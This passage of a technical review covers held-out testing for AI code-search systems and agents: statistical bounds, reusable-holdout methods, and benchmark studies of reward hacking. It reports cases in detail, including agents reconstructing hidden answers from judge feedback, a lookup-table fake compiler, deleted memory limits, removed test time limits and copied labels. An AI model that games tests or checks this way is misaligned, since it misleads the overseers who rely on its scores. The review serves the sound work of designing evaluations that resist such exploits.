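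Ai and colleagues made the same comparison on circle packing, where the task is to find one good arrangement of 26 circles in a square. Exposure changed the score by less than 1%. They explain that there is nothing to overfit, because the arrangement never has to work on any other case. Scores were also close to their ceiling, which left little room for exposure to raise them. Held-out scenarios make no sense for a task like this, and the builder's effort is better spent on an exact check that the circles don't overlap.

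### Practical advice from two sources

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs with language models. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its advice on ten case studies in which similar systems improved software for networks, databases and data centres. Both recommend checking results on separate data and limiting which parts of a program the search can change.

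Google Cloud recommends putting the scoring code in a file the model can't see and validating the winners on held-out data after the experiment. It also suggests checks that take little compute, such as searching candidates for forbidden commands and running each one twice on the same input. It warns that a program that finishes within microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer. Its guide gives no data on how well these measures work. The guide also recommends fixed random seeds, which amount to a fixed panel, so the held-out data need different seeds.

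Cheng and colleagues put more emphasis on the visible tests. They want these tests to be diverse, and they suggest penalizing long programs because hard-coding many cases takes a lot of code. They found that exploits became more frequent and subtler when the search could rewrite a whole file. One program deleted the variable that set a memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running. Another cut its costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data it should have sent. New workloads alone would probably not have exposed either program, since both tricks work on almost any workload. Restricting what the search can edit prevents the first trick, and checking that all the data arrive catches the second.

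The two sources differ most in how much they would tell the search. Google Cloud wants the scoring code hidden, while Cheng and colleagues recommend fairly detailed feedback. On a task about renting cheap cloud computers without missing deadlines, they compared three levels:

| Feedback to the search | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Full breakdown of every scenario | 10.2% |

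They attribute the lower result with full feedback to overfitting. This is plausible but uncertain, because the standard deviation between repeated runs in their main results for the same task was as high as 5% of the cost. Either way, the two pieces of advice are compatible, because a builder can explain the goal and describe failures on visible scenarios in detail while keeping the scoring code and every held-out scenario private.

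Their evidence for diverse tests is also weaker than the advice suggests. They say searching with a single pattern of computer availability led to worse results on unseen workloads. But the appendix they cite compares a search that used 3% of the training data with one that used all of it, and describes similar curves for both.

For the cloud task, Cheng and colleagues gave the search 30% of the recorded workloads and reported the final result on the full set. If the full set includes that 30%, as their description suggests, the reported figure partly measures performance on workloads the search had already seen. A program that saved 16% on those workloads and 10% on the others would be reported as saving 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 10, or 11.8%. Reporting the other 70% separately would show the 10% saving on unseen workloads and require no extra runs.

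## Calculating how many scenarios are needed and how often they can be reused

A held-out set must be large enough to catch exploits and measure scores accurately. It becomes less trustworthy each time its results influence the search. A builder can estimate both the required size and this loss of trustworthiness before the search starts.

### Catching an exploit

Suppose an exploit fails in a fraction p of all scenarios. Its chance of passing all n independently drawn scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p = 0.05, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 scenarios catch the exploit about 95% of the time.

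A search can produce many such candidates, and each one might pass every scenario by chance. With k of them, the expected number that pass all n scenarios is k(1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 candidates at p = 0.05, it takes 194 scenarios to bring this number below 0.05. The chance that any of them passes every scenario is then below 5% too, even if the candidates are closely related.

| Share of scenarios in which the exploit fails | Scenarios needed, one candidate | Scenarios needed, 1,000 candidates |
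|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 45 |
| 5% | 59 | 194 |
| 1% | 299 | 986 |
| 0% (invariant exploit) | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A thousandfold increase in candidates only about triples the number of scenarios needed, whereas catching an exploit that fails a fifth as often takes five times as many. It is therefore usually more efficient to choose conditions in which exploits are likely to fail than to draw more scenarios at random. However, a set chosen this way no longer represents ordinary use, so a candidate's average score on it doesn't estimate how well the candidate will do in ordinary use.

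The scenarios also have to be independent. If an exploit works the same way in all four orientations of a scenario, 60 tests made from 15 scenarios catch it no more often than 15 tests would, and at p = 0.05 it goes undetected 46% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that one failure is enough to reject a candidate. This rule is too strict if good candidates sometimes fail. In that case, the builder has to inspect each failure or compare average scores, and averages need a different calculation.

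### Measuring an average score

One candidate's average score on n held-out scenarios estimates its true average, meaning its average over every scenario the same source could produce. If the scenarios are independent, each score lies between 0 and 1, and the candidate was chosen without any knowledge of the held-out scenarios, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the two averages differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

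Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, extend this to k candidates by adding up their chances of error. The probability that at least one average is off by more than ε is at most 2ke^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 candidates and a 5% risk, ε is about 0.16 for 200 scenarios and 0.07 for 1,000. For a single candidate, ε is about 0.10 and 0.04. Here too, adding candidates raises ε only slightly, because k appears only inside a logarithm. Halving ε takes four times as many scenarios, and measuring all 1,000 candidates to within two percentage points would take about 13,000.

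### What each reply gives away

The formula assumes that the builder had the full list of candidates before using the held-out tests. *Adaptive reuse* breaks this assumption because the search uses the same tests repeatedly, and earlier results influence later candidates. A candidate can then score well because it happens to suit those particular scenarios.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that the calculation can be fixed by counting the possible histories of evaluator replies. If information about the held-out tests reaches the search only through these replies, and the replies fit into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible histories. Each history leads to particular candidates, so the builder could in principle list every candidate that might arise under any history. The formula applies to that list because the list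 doesn't depend on which scenarios are in the set.

Suppose a search receives 400 yes-or-no replies, such as whether each submission beat the best so far, and then produces 1,000 final candidates. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of replies, each with its own 1,000 candidates. Using k = 1,000 × 2⁴⁰⁰ in the formula raises ε at n = 1,000 from 0.07 to about 0.38. Reducing ε to 0.07 again would take about 27,000 scenarios.

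The amount of information in each reply matters as much as the number of replies. An exact score on 1,000 pass-or-fail scenarios can take 1,001 values, so it can carry about ten bits.

| What the search learns from 1,000 held-out scenarios | Largest error in the final scores, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 |
| 400 yes-or-no replies, stopping after the seventh "yes" | 0.15 |
| 400 yes-or-no replies | 0.38 |
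| 400 exact scores | No guarantee (the formula gives more than 1) |

The second row is much better than the third because there are far fewer ways to place seven "yes" replies among 400 than to fill in all 400 freely.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the common advice to keep several test sets and, after each round, demote the one just used to a validation set, which may guide later choices. The same arithmetic shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a builder has 1,000 scenarios and wants to check one candidate in each of five rounds. Five separate sets of 200 give an error of at most 0.12. A single set of 1,000, used in all five rounds, gives an error of at most 0.06 if the search receives only "yes" or "no" and at most 0.13 if it receives exact scores. Splitting therefore makes sense when somebody needs detailed results after each round, but it wastes scenarios when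 a yes-or-no answer is enough.

All these figures assume that the scenarios are independent draws from one source, that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the search has no access to the held-out tests beyond the replies. The figures are for the worst case, so they bound a score's error but don't predict its actual size. They account only for error from the random choice of scenarios. Adding more scenarios won't correct for a source that differs from real use or a scoring rule that accepts an exploit.

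### Overfitting by majority vote

Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that uses yes-or-no replies to overfit to hidden answers, which are a string of zeros and ones. The attacker submits random strings, keeps those that match at least half of the hidden answers, and takes a majority vote among them at each position. Each kept string is very slightly better than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

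By a rough calculation, combining 400 random strings would produce a string that scores 64% on 1,000 hidden answers. Picking the best of the 400 would score about 55%. Either method would score 50% on new answers, so the combined string's score is overstated by 14 points. This is well below the limit of 38 points, but the attacker achieved it without reading any of the questions.

An analyst can also overfit by accident. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. Because the labels were random, the classifier's true accuracy was 50%. It scored over 63% on the held-out records because the analyst had already used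 them to choose the attributes.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a procedure that lets an analyst consult a held-out set many times. For each candidate, it compares the average score on the visible tests with the average on the held-out tests. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the visible score, which reveals only that the scores roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The procedure stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

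The noise, an idea borrowed from methods for protecting people's privacy in databases, makes it hard to learn how any one scenario affected a reply. A search that rarely overfits can involve a great many questions, because only disagreements use up the budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than the square of that size.

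The guarantee is much less useful for a small held-out set. For 400 questions, ten disagreements, answers within 0.1 and 95% confidence, the constants in the theorem by Dwork and colleagues require about 16 million held-out scenarios. They don't intend those constants for direct use. In their simulation, a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01 prevented overfitting with 10,000 held-out records, and the analyst could still find a good classifier when some attributes did predict the label. A builder who copies those settings is relying on the simulation rather than the proof.

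### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their method, the Ladder, for competition leaderboards. It tracks the best score so far and releases a new one only if a submission beats it by a set margin, rounding the new score to a multiple of that margin. Every other submission gets the old best score, whether it was slightly better or far worse.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.1 allows only about ten improvements, which keeps the number of possible histories small, as in the table's second row. With 1,000 scenarios and 400 submissions, Blum and Hardt's proof puts the reported best score within about 0.34 of the true best. This is only slightly better than 0.38, but the bound rises only to about 0.40 with 40,000 submissions, when ordinary yes-or-no replies would offer no guarantee.

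The margin hides small improvements, which a search may need. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that uses the data to set the margin, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one. They don't prove that this version works, but it did well in two tests. Under the majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels, its bias stayed small, while the bias of an ordinary leaderboard grew rapidly. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, and only a few neighbouring places changed in the top ten.

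*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that if one participant holds many accounts, the number of scenarios the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Twenty agents that share what they learn are in the same position as one participant with twenty accounts, so the builder should compare all the agents' submissions with a single best score.

A search that improves one program step by step mainly has to determine whether each new version is better than the last. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*, developed a method for this called REUSE. It uses only the scenarios where the two versions get different results, and tests whether the new version wins more of them than coin flips would explain. REUSE reports to the search only which version won, if any. It divides the permitted risk of error among all the histories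 that could have led to each comparison, so later versions need stronger evidence.

Suppose there are 2,000 scenarios, eight proposals per round and a 5% risk for the whole run, and that two versions typically differ on 10% of scenarios. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest reliably detectable improvement is about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 6.9 points by round 100, after five accepted changes. With 10,000 scenarios, the figures would be 1.2 and 3.1 points.

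In the REUSE experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies forest cover. Under some of the other methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final programs scored within 0.04 percentage points of those from the best other method. The gap was small partly because the language model could also learn freely from 20,000 development examples. The experiment used one dataset and a small model that chose among standard components, so a more inventive search might behave differently.

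### Why competitions overfit so little

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, shows contestants a public score on one part of the test data and uses another part only once, for the final ranking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), co-written by Moritz Hardt, cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reusing test data leads to overfitting. Hardt also co-wrote *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019), which examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and reported little evidence of substantial overfitting.

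Researchers found much the same when they collected new test images for two heavily used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the models kept roughly the same ranking. Most of the drop seems to come from slight differences in the new images, which is a problem with the source of the scenarios rather than their reuse.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately broke the rule against tuning on test data. For each architecture, they picked the best of 30 random settings twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing by test score inflated the scores on all five benchmarks, usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data was split. The ranking of architectures barely changed when all of them were tuned the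 same way. The experiment provides little evidence about adaptive reuse, because the settings were random and no result influenced the next attempt. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at earlier tuning studies and found no harm from this kind of selection in about 60% of runs.

Reusing a test set may cause much less overfitting in practice than in the worst case for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who consult the test set only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit. Learning that a guess was wrong reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000 categories.

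Another explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. A strategy that fits into a sentence or two can't contain much information about particular test cases, however many scores its inventor saw.

### Whether this carries over to AI agents

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested that explanation on AI agents, which can start again with no memory of earlier work. One agent developed a machine-learning model using scores on validation data it couldn't see. A second agent then received the training data and a description of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Across eight datasets, the second agent largely matched the first one's results.

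They also replaced the scores with a one-bit version of the Ladder, which told the agent only whether it had improved on its best model. The agents did as well as with full scores, or better, which is the best evidence that a builder can reveal very little and still get a good result. With 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 submissions, up to seven of them improvements, the guaranteed error was 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

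The agents overfitted more when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent had improved its score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Short descriptions could not reproduce these gains. The low overfitting in the first experiments therefore depended on what the agents could see and what they were told to do. Agents may also overfit without such instructions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes frontier models that fitted their programs to a benchmark's configurations although nobody had prompted them to cheat.

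Hiding the test data doesn't prevent exploits if the replies to submissions reveal too much. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, is a set of 134 tasks in which agents work for at least 12 hours and submit results to a separate judge with hidden test cases. Its Appendix C describes exploits the developers found while building and stress-testing the tasks.

In one task, the agent had to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the judge returned the absolute error for each hidden case. The agent could use these errors to solve for the answers. If a guess of 0 has an error of 3, the answer must be 3 or −3, and a second guess shows which. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent reconstructed the hidden answers and put them in a lookup table. The table scored 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. Adding hidden cases would have slowed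 the agent down, but returning less detail would have been far more effective.

Two other cases involved randomness. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed from its program because more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. In a task to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk, the judge at first ran only one episode, always with the same seed. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes.

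These cases need different remedies. For the walking robot, the developers switched to a hidden set of many seeds. The same change would also make the NetHack scores less variable, but the winner of 311 noisy attempts would still have to be run again to get an unbiased score.

The developers also limited the number of submissions, made agents wait between them, and combined or removed feedback that could reveal answers. They concede that these controls don't stop every adaptive attack. For example, the majority-vote attack needs only one overall score per submission. The cases come from development, and the developers revised or dropped the affected tasks, so the cases show what agents can do but not how often they do it.

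*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents exploit a test when they have access to the answers. Thirteen models worked on 34 machine-learning tasks for up to 30 rounds, while a simulated user kept demanding a higher score on a public test set. The correct labels for that set were in the agent's workspace, and a private set was hidden. Agents exploited the labels in 403 of the 1,326 runs (462 according to the paper's conclusion), usually by copying them or training on them. This happened in every task and with 12 of the 13 models. One run on recognising Japanese characters got a perfect 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private set.

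No sample-size formula applies to a public set like this, because the agents could read the answers directly. The study found that the first exploit came after 20 rounds on average with a politely encouraging user, and after four with an insistent one. It also tested different instructions, with only 12 runs for each version of the prompt. An explicit ban on using the public labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced the number of exploitative runs from 12 to one. With a milder reminder that the labels belonged to a held-out test, nine runs were still exploitative. A ban is worth including because it is easy to add, but removing the labels is safer.

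### Held-out suites that are too coarse

A held-out set can also be too small to measure anything precisely. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) studied a search that wrote short Python programs for four tasks. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from an AI judge. Gozel had set a rule in advance for which tasks to admit, but it excluded all four because one was too easy and the held-out suites for the other three were too coarse to resolve a gap. The four suites had only 13 checks in total. Gozel ran the experiment anyway and reported the rule as a design error.

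The suites were good enough to catch a large failure on a task to merge number ranges that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs got a high score from the evaluator but failed the held-out suite. The winning program merged the range 1–2 with 3–4, although they don't touch, and the AI judge praised the faulty line. A held-out check with randomised inputs caught the error on the first input.

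The suites could not measure how wrong the programs were. The task had three held-out checks, so a program could score only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The final programs scored 0.67. Gozel later noticed that one of the checks tested for something the task did not require, and removing it lowered the score to 0.50, although the programs had not changed. The error formula does not apply to suites like these, because somebody chose the checks by hand instead of drawing them at random.

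Gozel suggests counting only the held-out checks that add information. A held-out check is *reachable* if some known wrong program passes every visible test but fails that check. Builders can identify reachable checks by running deliberately broken programs through both the visible and held-out suites. Gozel wrote 16 such programs, and the held-out suites caught 15. Of the 13 checks, 12 were reachable. The exception was the one check the task didn't justify. It was meant to catch programs that reorder the caller's list, but its list was already in order, so every program passed.

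## Interpreting a gap between visible and held-out scores

Suppose a program passes 98% of its visible tests but only 60% of its held-out tests, and both sets are large enough to rule out chance. The *gap*, the visible score minus the held-out score, is 38 percentage points. The visible score therefore overstates how well the program handles cases like those in the held-out set, but the gap doesn't show why.

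The program may contain an exploit, an ordinary bug that the visible tests didn't trigger, or a missed edge case. The program may also be right and some of the held-out tests wrong.

### Thirty programs built from scratch

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured gaps on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, starter code and a set of visible tests that check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test might do all three in one query. A reference program passes every test in both sets.

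The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool running several other models. An outer search loop repeatedly asked each agent for a better version. Visible scores ended close to the maximum in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three search methods.

Gaps were larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

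Longer tasks have fewer visible tests per line of code, which probably explains part of the trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long ones average 54 for 45,600 lines, so the number of tests per thousand lines falls from about ten to about one. Zhao and colleagues make the related point that the number of possible feature interactions grows much faster than the number of single-feature tests.

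Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero, and the worst gaps often grew. An earlier version of the study, in the paper's appendix, found something similar on 43 GPU kernel tasks. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the real goal was faster training of a whole model. The share of tasks that improved kernel speed exceeded the share that improved training speed by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

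The earlier study counted every kernel that improved only on the first measure as reward hacking, meaning that it exploited the score. That seems too harsh, because a correct kernel that is twice as fast could still count as a hack. If an operation takes 4% of the training time, doubling its speed saves at most 2%, and a little overhead can cancel that saving.

One SpecBench run did produce a blatant exploit. The task was to write a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" calculated a fingerprint of the program it received, looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that scored 53% on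 the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search chose the table because it compared candidates only by visible score.

### Whether a gap is evidence of reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap" and treat any value above zero as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Countdown-Code*, writing that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking", because ordinary mistakes have the same effect.

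Two programs from their experiments show the difficulty. In one task, the visible tests expected 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9. A model's program returned those answers for those two lists and 0 for everything else. In another task, the program had to work out how long a game character stays poisoned, given the time and duration of each attack. The model wrote a general method but made a mistake with overlapping attacks. If attacks at seconds 1 and 2 each last two seconds, the character is poisoned for three seconds, but the program returns two. The program passed all the visible tests because none of them had overlapping attacks.

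Both programs pass the visible tests but don't solve the problem in general. Khalifa and colleagues count the first as reward hacking and the second as an ordinary bug, a difference that one can see only by reading the code.

Zhao and colleagues reply that their specifications already require every combination in the held-out tests and state that people will use the features together. A program that met the specification would pass both sets, as the reference program does. This is a good answer to the complaint that the held-out tests are unfair, and it means a program with a gap is unfinished. But it doesn't explain how the program passed the visible tests, since an honest programmer of limited skill could leave the same gap.

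The paper reports that weaker models, as ranked by a general exam called MMLU, had larger gaps, but this may mean only that weaker models write worse programs. When every model scores close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100 minus the held-out score. A model that scores 97 on the visible tests and 80 on the held-out tests has a gap of 17, and one that scores 97 and 50 has a gap of 47. Ranking models by gap is then almost the same as ranking them by held-out score.

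Weaker models could still be gaming the tests more. Thaman's agents took more shortcuts on harder tasks, and any task is harder for a weaker model. But the programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected by hand suggest this explains only a small part of the gap. Deliberate exploits like the table were rare. A much more common problem was what they call feature isolation, in which the agent writes a separate routine for each feature and the routines don't share the information they need to work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking. Weaker models produced more programs like this and fewer genuine solutions.

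*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating directly by giving agents coding tasks whose tests contradict the description, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. More capable models generally cheated more often, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. Newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, so capability alone doesn't determine how much a model cheats. Still, the steady decline of SpecBench's gap in stronger models would be surprising if the gap mainly measured cheating.

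Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of feature combinations to the visible set, without changing the held-out set. If the agents could already make features work together and only lacked a reason to, this should have closed the gap. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth nine points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The researchers conclude that some combinations are hard to get right.

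The clearest case of a gap without gaming is Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Nobody optimised it for SpecBench, yet it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. It handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Its developer had tested it on more than 900 C programs from a well-known suite, but these were all valid, so the missing checks had gone unnoticed.

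Of the 299 held-out tests for the compiler task, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code. A compiler that translated every valid program correctly but caught no errors would have a gap of about 20 points. Zhao and colleagues describe the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking too, since the compiler was optimised for a suite with a blind spot, but it seems more accurate to call the compiler incomplete. The gap is a good measure of how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, which is what users most need to know, but a poor measure of how often agents cheat.

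In some designs, a gap is close to proof of an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues built a puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file for its answer and another containing the test, and it can change both. A hidden check then applies the original test's rules to the original numbers. Because both checks have the same requirements, an answer can pass one and fail the other only if the model has altered the numbers, the target or the test. SpecBench's two test sets deliberately cover different things, so a model can pass the visible set and fail the held-out set without cheating.

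### Contest problems and a human reviewer

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) examined what caused each gap. It used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions, and held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted every problem. The agents could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. A person reviewed the submissions that looked suspicious to an AI judge, failed only held-out tests, or came with edited test files.

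Only 14 of the 462 submissions passed all the visible tests and failed a held-out one. The review sorted them as follows.

| What the reviewer found | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as hard-coded answers | 7 |
| A rule of thumb that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 |
| A correct method that was too slow for a held-out test | 3 |
| A missed edge case | 1 |

Four of the 14 flagged solutions were legitimate attempts. The share of legitimate attempts was higher on well-made problems, because five of the seven hacks came from nine problems with ambiguous or faulty tests. On the other 145 problems, the held-out tests flagged two hacks, three rules of thumb and four legitimate attempts. Each legitimate attempt failed only one held-out test.

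The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. On the well-made problems, six of Claude Code's rules of thumb passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and three of those passed every held-out test too. For example, one of Claude Code's rules of thumb tried every possibility for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, on the guess that most large test cases had the answer 0. A guess that suits the visible cases is likely to suit held-out cases drawn from the same distribution, as these were.

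Some attempts at cheating leave no gap because they don't work. On two of the well-made problems, Claude Code hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests.

The AI judge saw the problem statement and the final code, but not the tests. On the well-made problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission as a hack and missed no known hacks, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. When a submission had passed only the visible tests and GPT-5 called it legitimate, the reviewer always agreed. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added very little beyond the judge.

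This conclusion rests on 12 known hacks. The reviewer only spot-checked the submissions that no method flagged, so an exploit that fooled every method would not appear in the error counts. Contest solutions are also short enough for a model to read in full. Gabor and colleagues point out that AI judges in the *ImpossibleBench* study did much worse on SWE-bench, whose tasks involve whole software projects.

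EvilGenie and SpecBench used held-out tests for different purposes, which is why they seem to disagree about the tests' value. EvilGenie held out more cases of the same kind and looked for cheating, which the judge could usually recognise in the code. SpecBench held out a harder kind of case and mostly found incomplete programs. A judge looking only for cheating would probably pass the database with isolated features, because it contains no cheating. Builders need the harder tests to find out whether a program works, and they also have to examine the code if they want to count exploits.

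### When the held-out test is wrong

The nine ambiguous problems in EvilGenie show how a bad test can create a gap. One problem asks for a pair of numbers with a certain property. For one input, any positive number paired with 1 is correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. A correct program will almost certainly fail this test, so it will appear to have a gap if the test is held out. If the test is visible, hard-coding the answer is nearly the only way to pass. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems and on one of the other 145.

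Faulty tests also complicate the results from SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had a model write a patch for each report and, separately, a test based on the report. Of the patches that passed this test, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The researchers then let the models revise patches that had failed the generated test. Claude produced 22 more patches that passed it, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised Claude's overall failure rate to 25.5%.

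Ahmed and colleagues say that weak patches and weak generated tests could both be responsible, and they did not try to separate the two. Flaws in the hidden tests are a third possible cause. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that software engineers had already screened for bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that an OpenAI model often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests or descriptions. That is 16% of the whole set, even if every problem outside the audit is sound.

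In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a patch that fixes the bug without creating a function with that name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the description mentions only one. Some of the patches that Ahmed and colleagues counted as overfitted may therefore have been correct.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the audit found about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some tests rejected correct programs, and others checked so little that incomplete ones could pass. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, used an AI judge as the standard and estimated that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct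 patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

With error rates like these, more than half of all held-out failures can be false alarms. Suppose 100 candidates pass the visible tests and 80 of them are correct. If the held-out tests reject 24% of correct programs, they will reject about 19 of the 80. If they accept 8.5% of wrong programs, they will reject about 18 of the other 20. Slightly more than half of the rejected candidates would then be correct.

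### Large gaps, small gaps and no gap

The size of a gap can help reveal reward hacking if the builder knows how large the gap usually is without it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but stopped working on a hidden set. In one task, an agent could look up the average result for each user instead of predicting it, but the hidden set contained only new users. On the task scored by accuracy, the median gap was 25 points for runs judged to be reward hacking and half a point for the rest. About 70% of the runs without hacking scored worse on the hidden set, so a small drop is weak evidence of hacking.

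The separation is partly a result of the method, because the AI judges saw the hidden scores before classifying the runs. It also doesn't hold for every kind of task. The incomplete database in SpecBench had a 65-point gap without any deliberate exploit.

A gap of zero is even harder to interpret. On the compiler task, some programs had no gap because they didn't work at all and failed both test sets. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, since any finite set of tests leaves something out. An invariant exploit, such as copying the last value in Ai and colleagues' experiment, also leaves no gap.

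A difference in difficulty between the two test sets can also hide an exploit. If the held-out tests happen to be ten points easier than the visible ones, an exploit that adds ten points to the visible score leaves no gap, and the comparison won't reveal it unless the builder has also scored a reference solution on both sets.

An agent can tamper with the tests without creating a gap between visible and held-out scores if its program is also correct. In one EvilGenie run, Gemini edited the test script and removed its time limit, but its program would have passed the original script anyway. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts such runs as reward hacking because it classifies what the agent did, not whether the program works. The edit should matter to anyone deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised, even though someone who only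 wants the program can ignore it.

### Diagnosing a gap

The natural first step is to read the code. This is easiest with a failed held-out test, because the reader can follow its input to the point where the program goes wrong. Suspicious signs include values copied from the visible tests, a constant returned for every input, and any attempt to open the test files. Khalifa and colleagues used a small AI model to look for copied values and constants, and its agreement with human readers was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

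An AI judge should see the tests as well as the code. Gabor and colleagues withheld the tests from GPT-5, which missed two hacks in which the agent had matched a wrong expected answer, probably because these looked like ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 also wrongly flagged some submissions as hacks. One of them calculated the right answer and then used stored values to match the exact number of decimal places a test required. The reviewer did not count this as a hack because the program had solved the problem.

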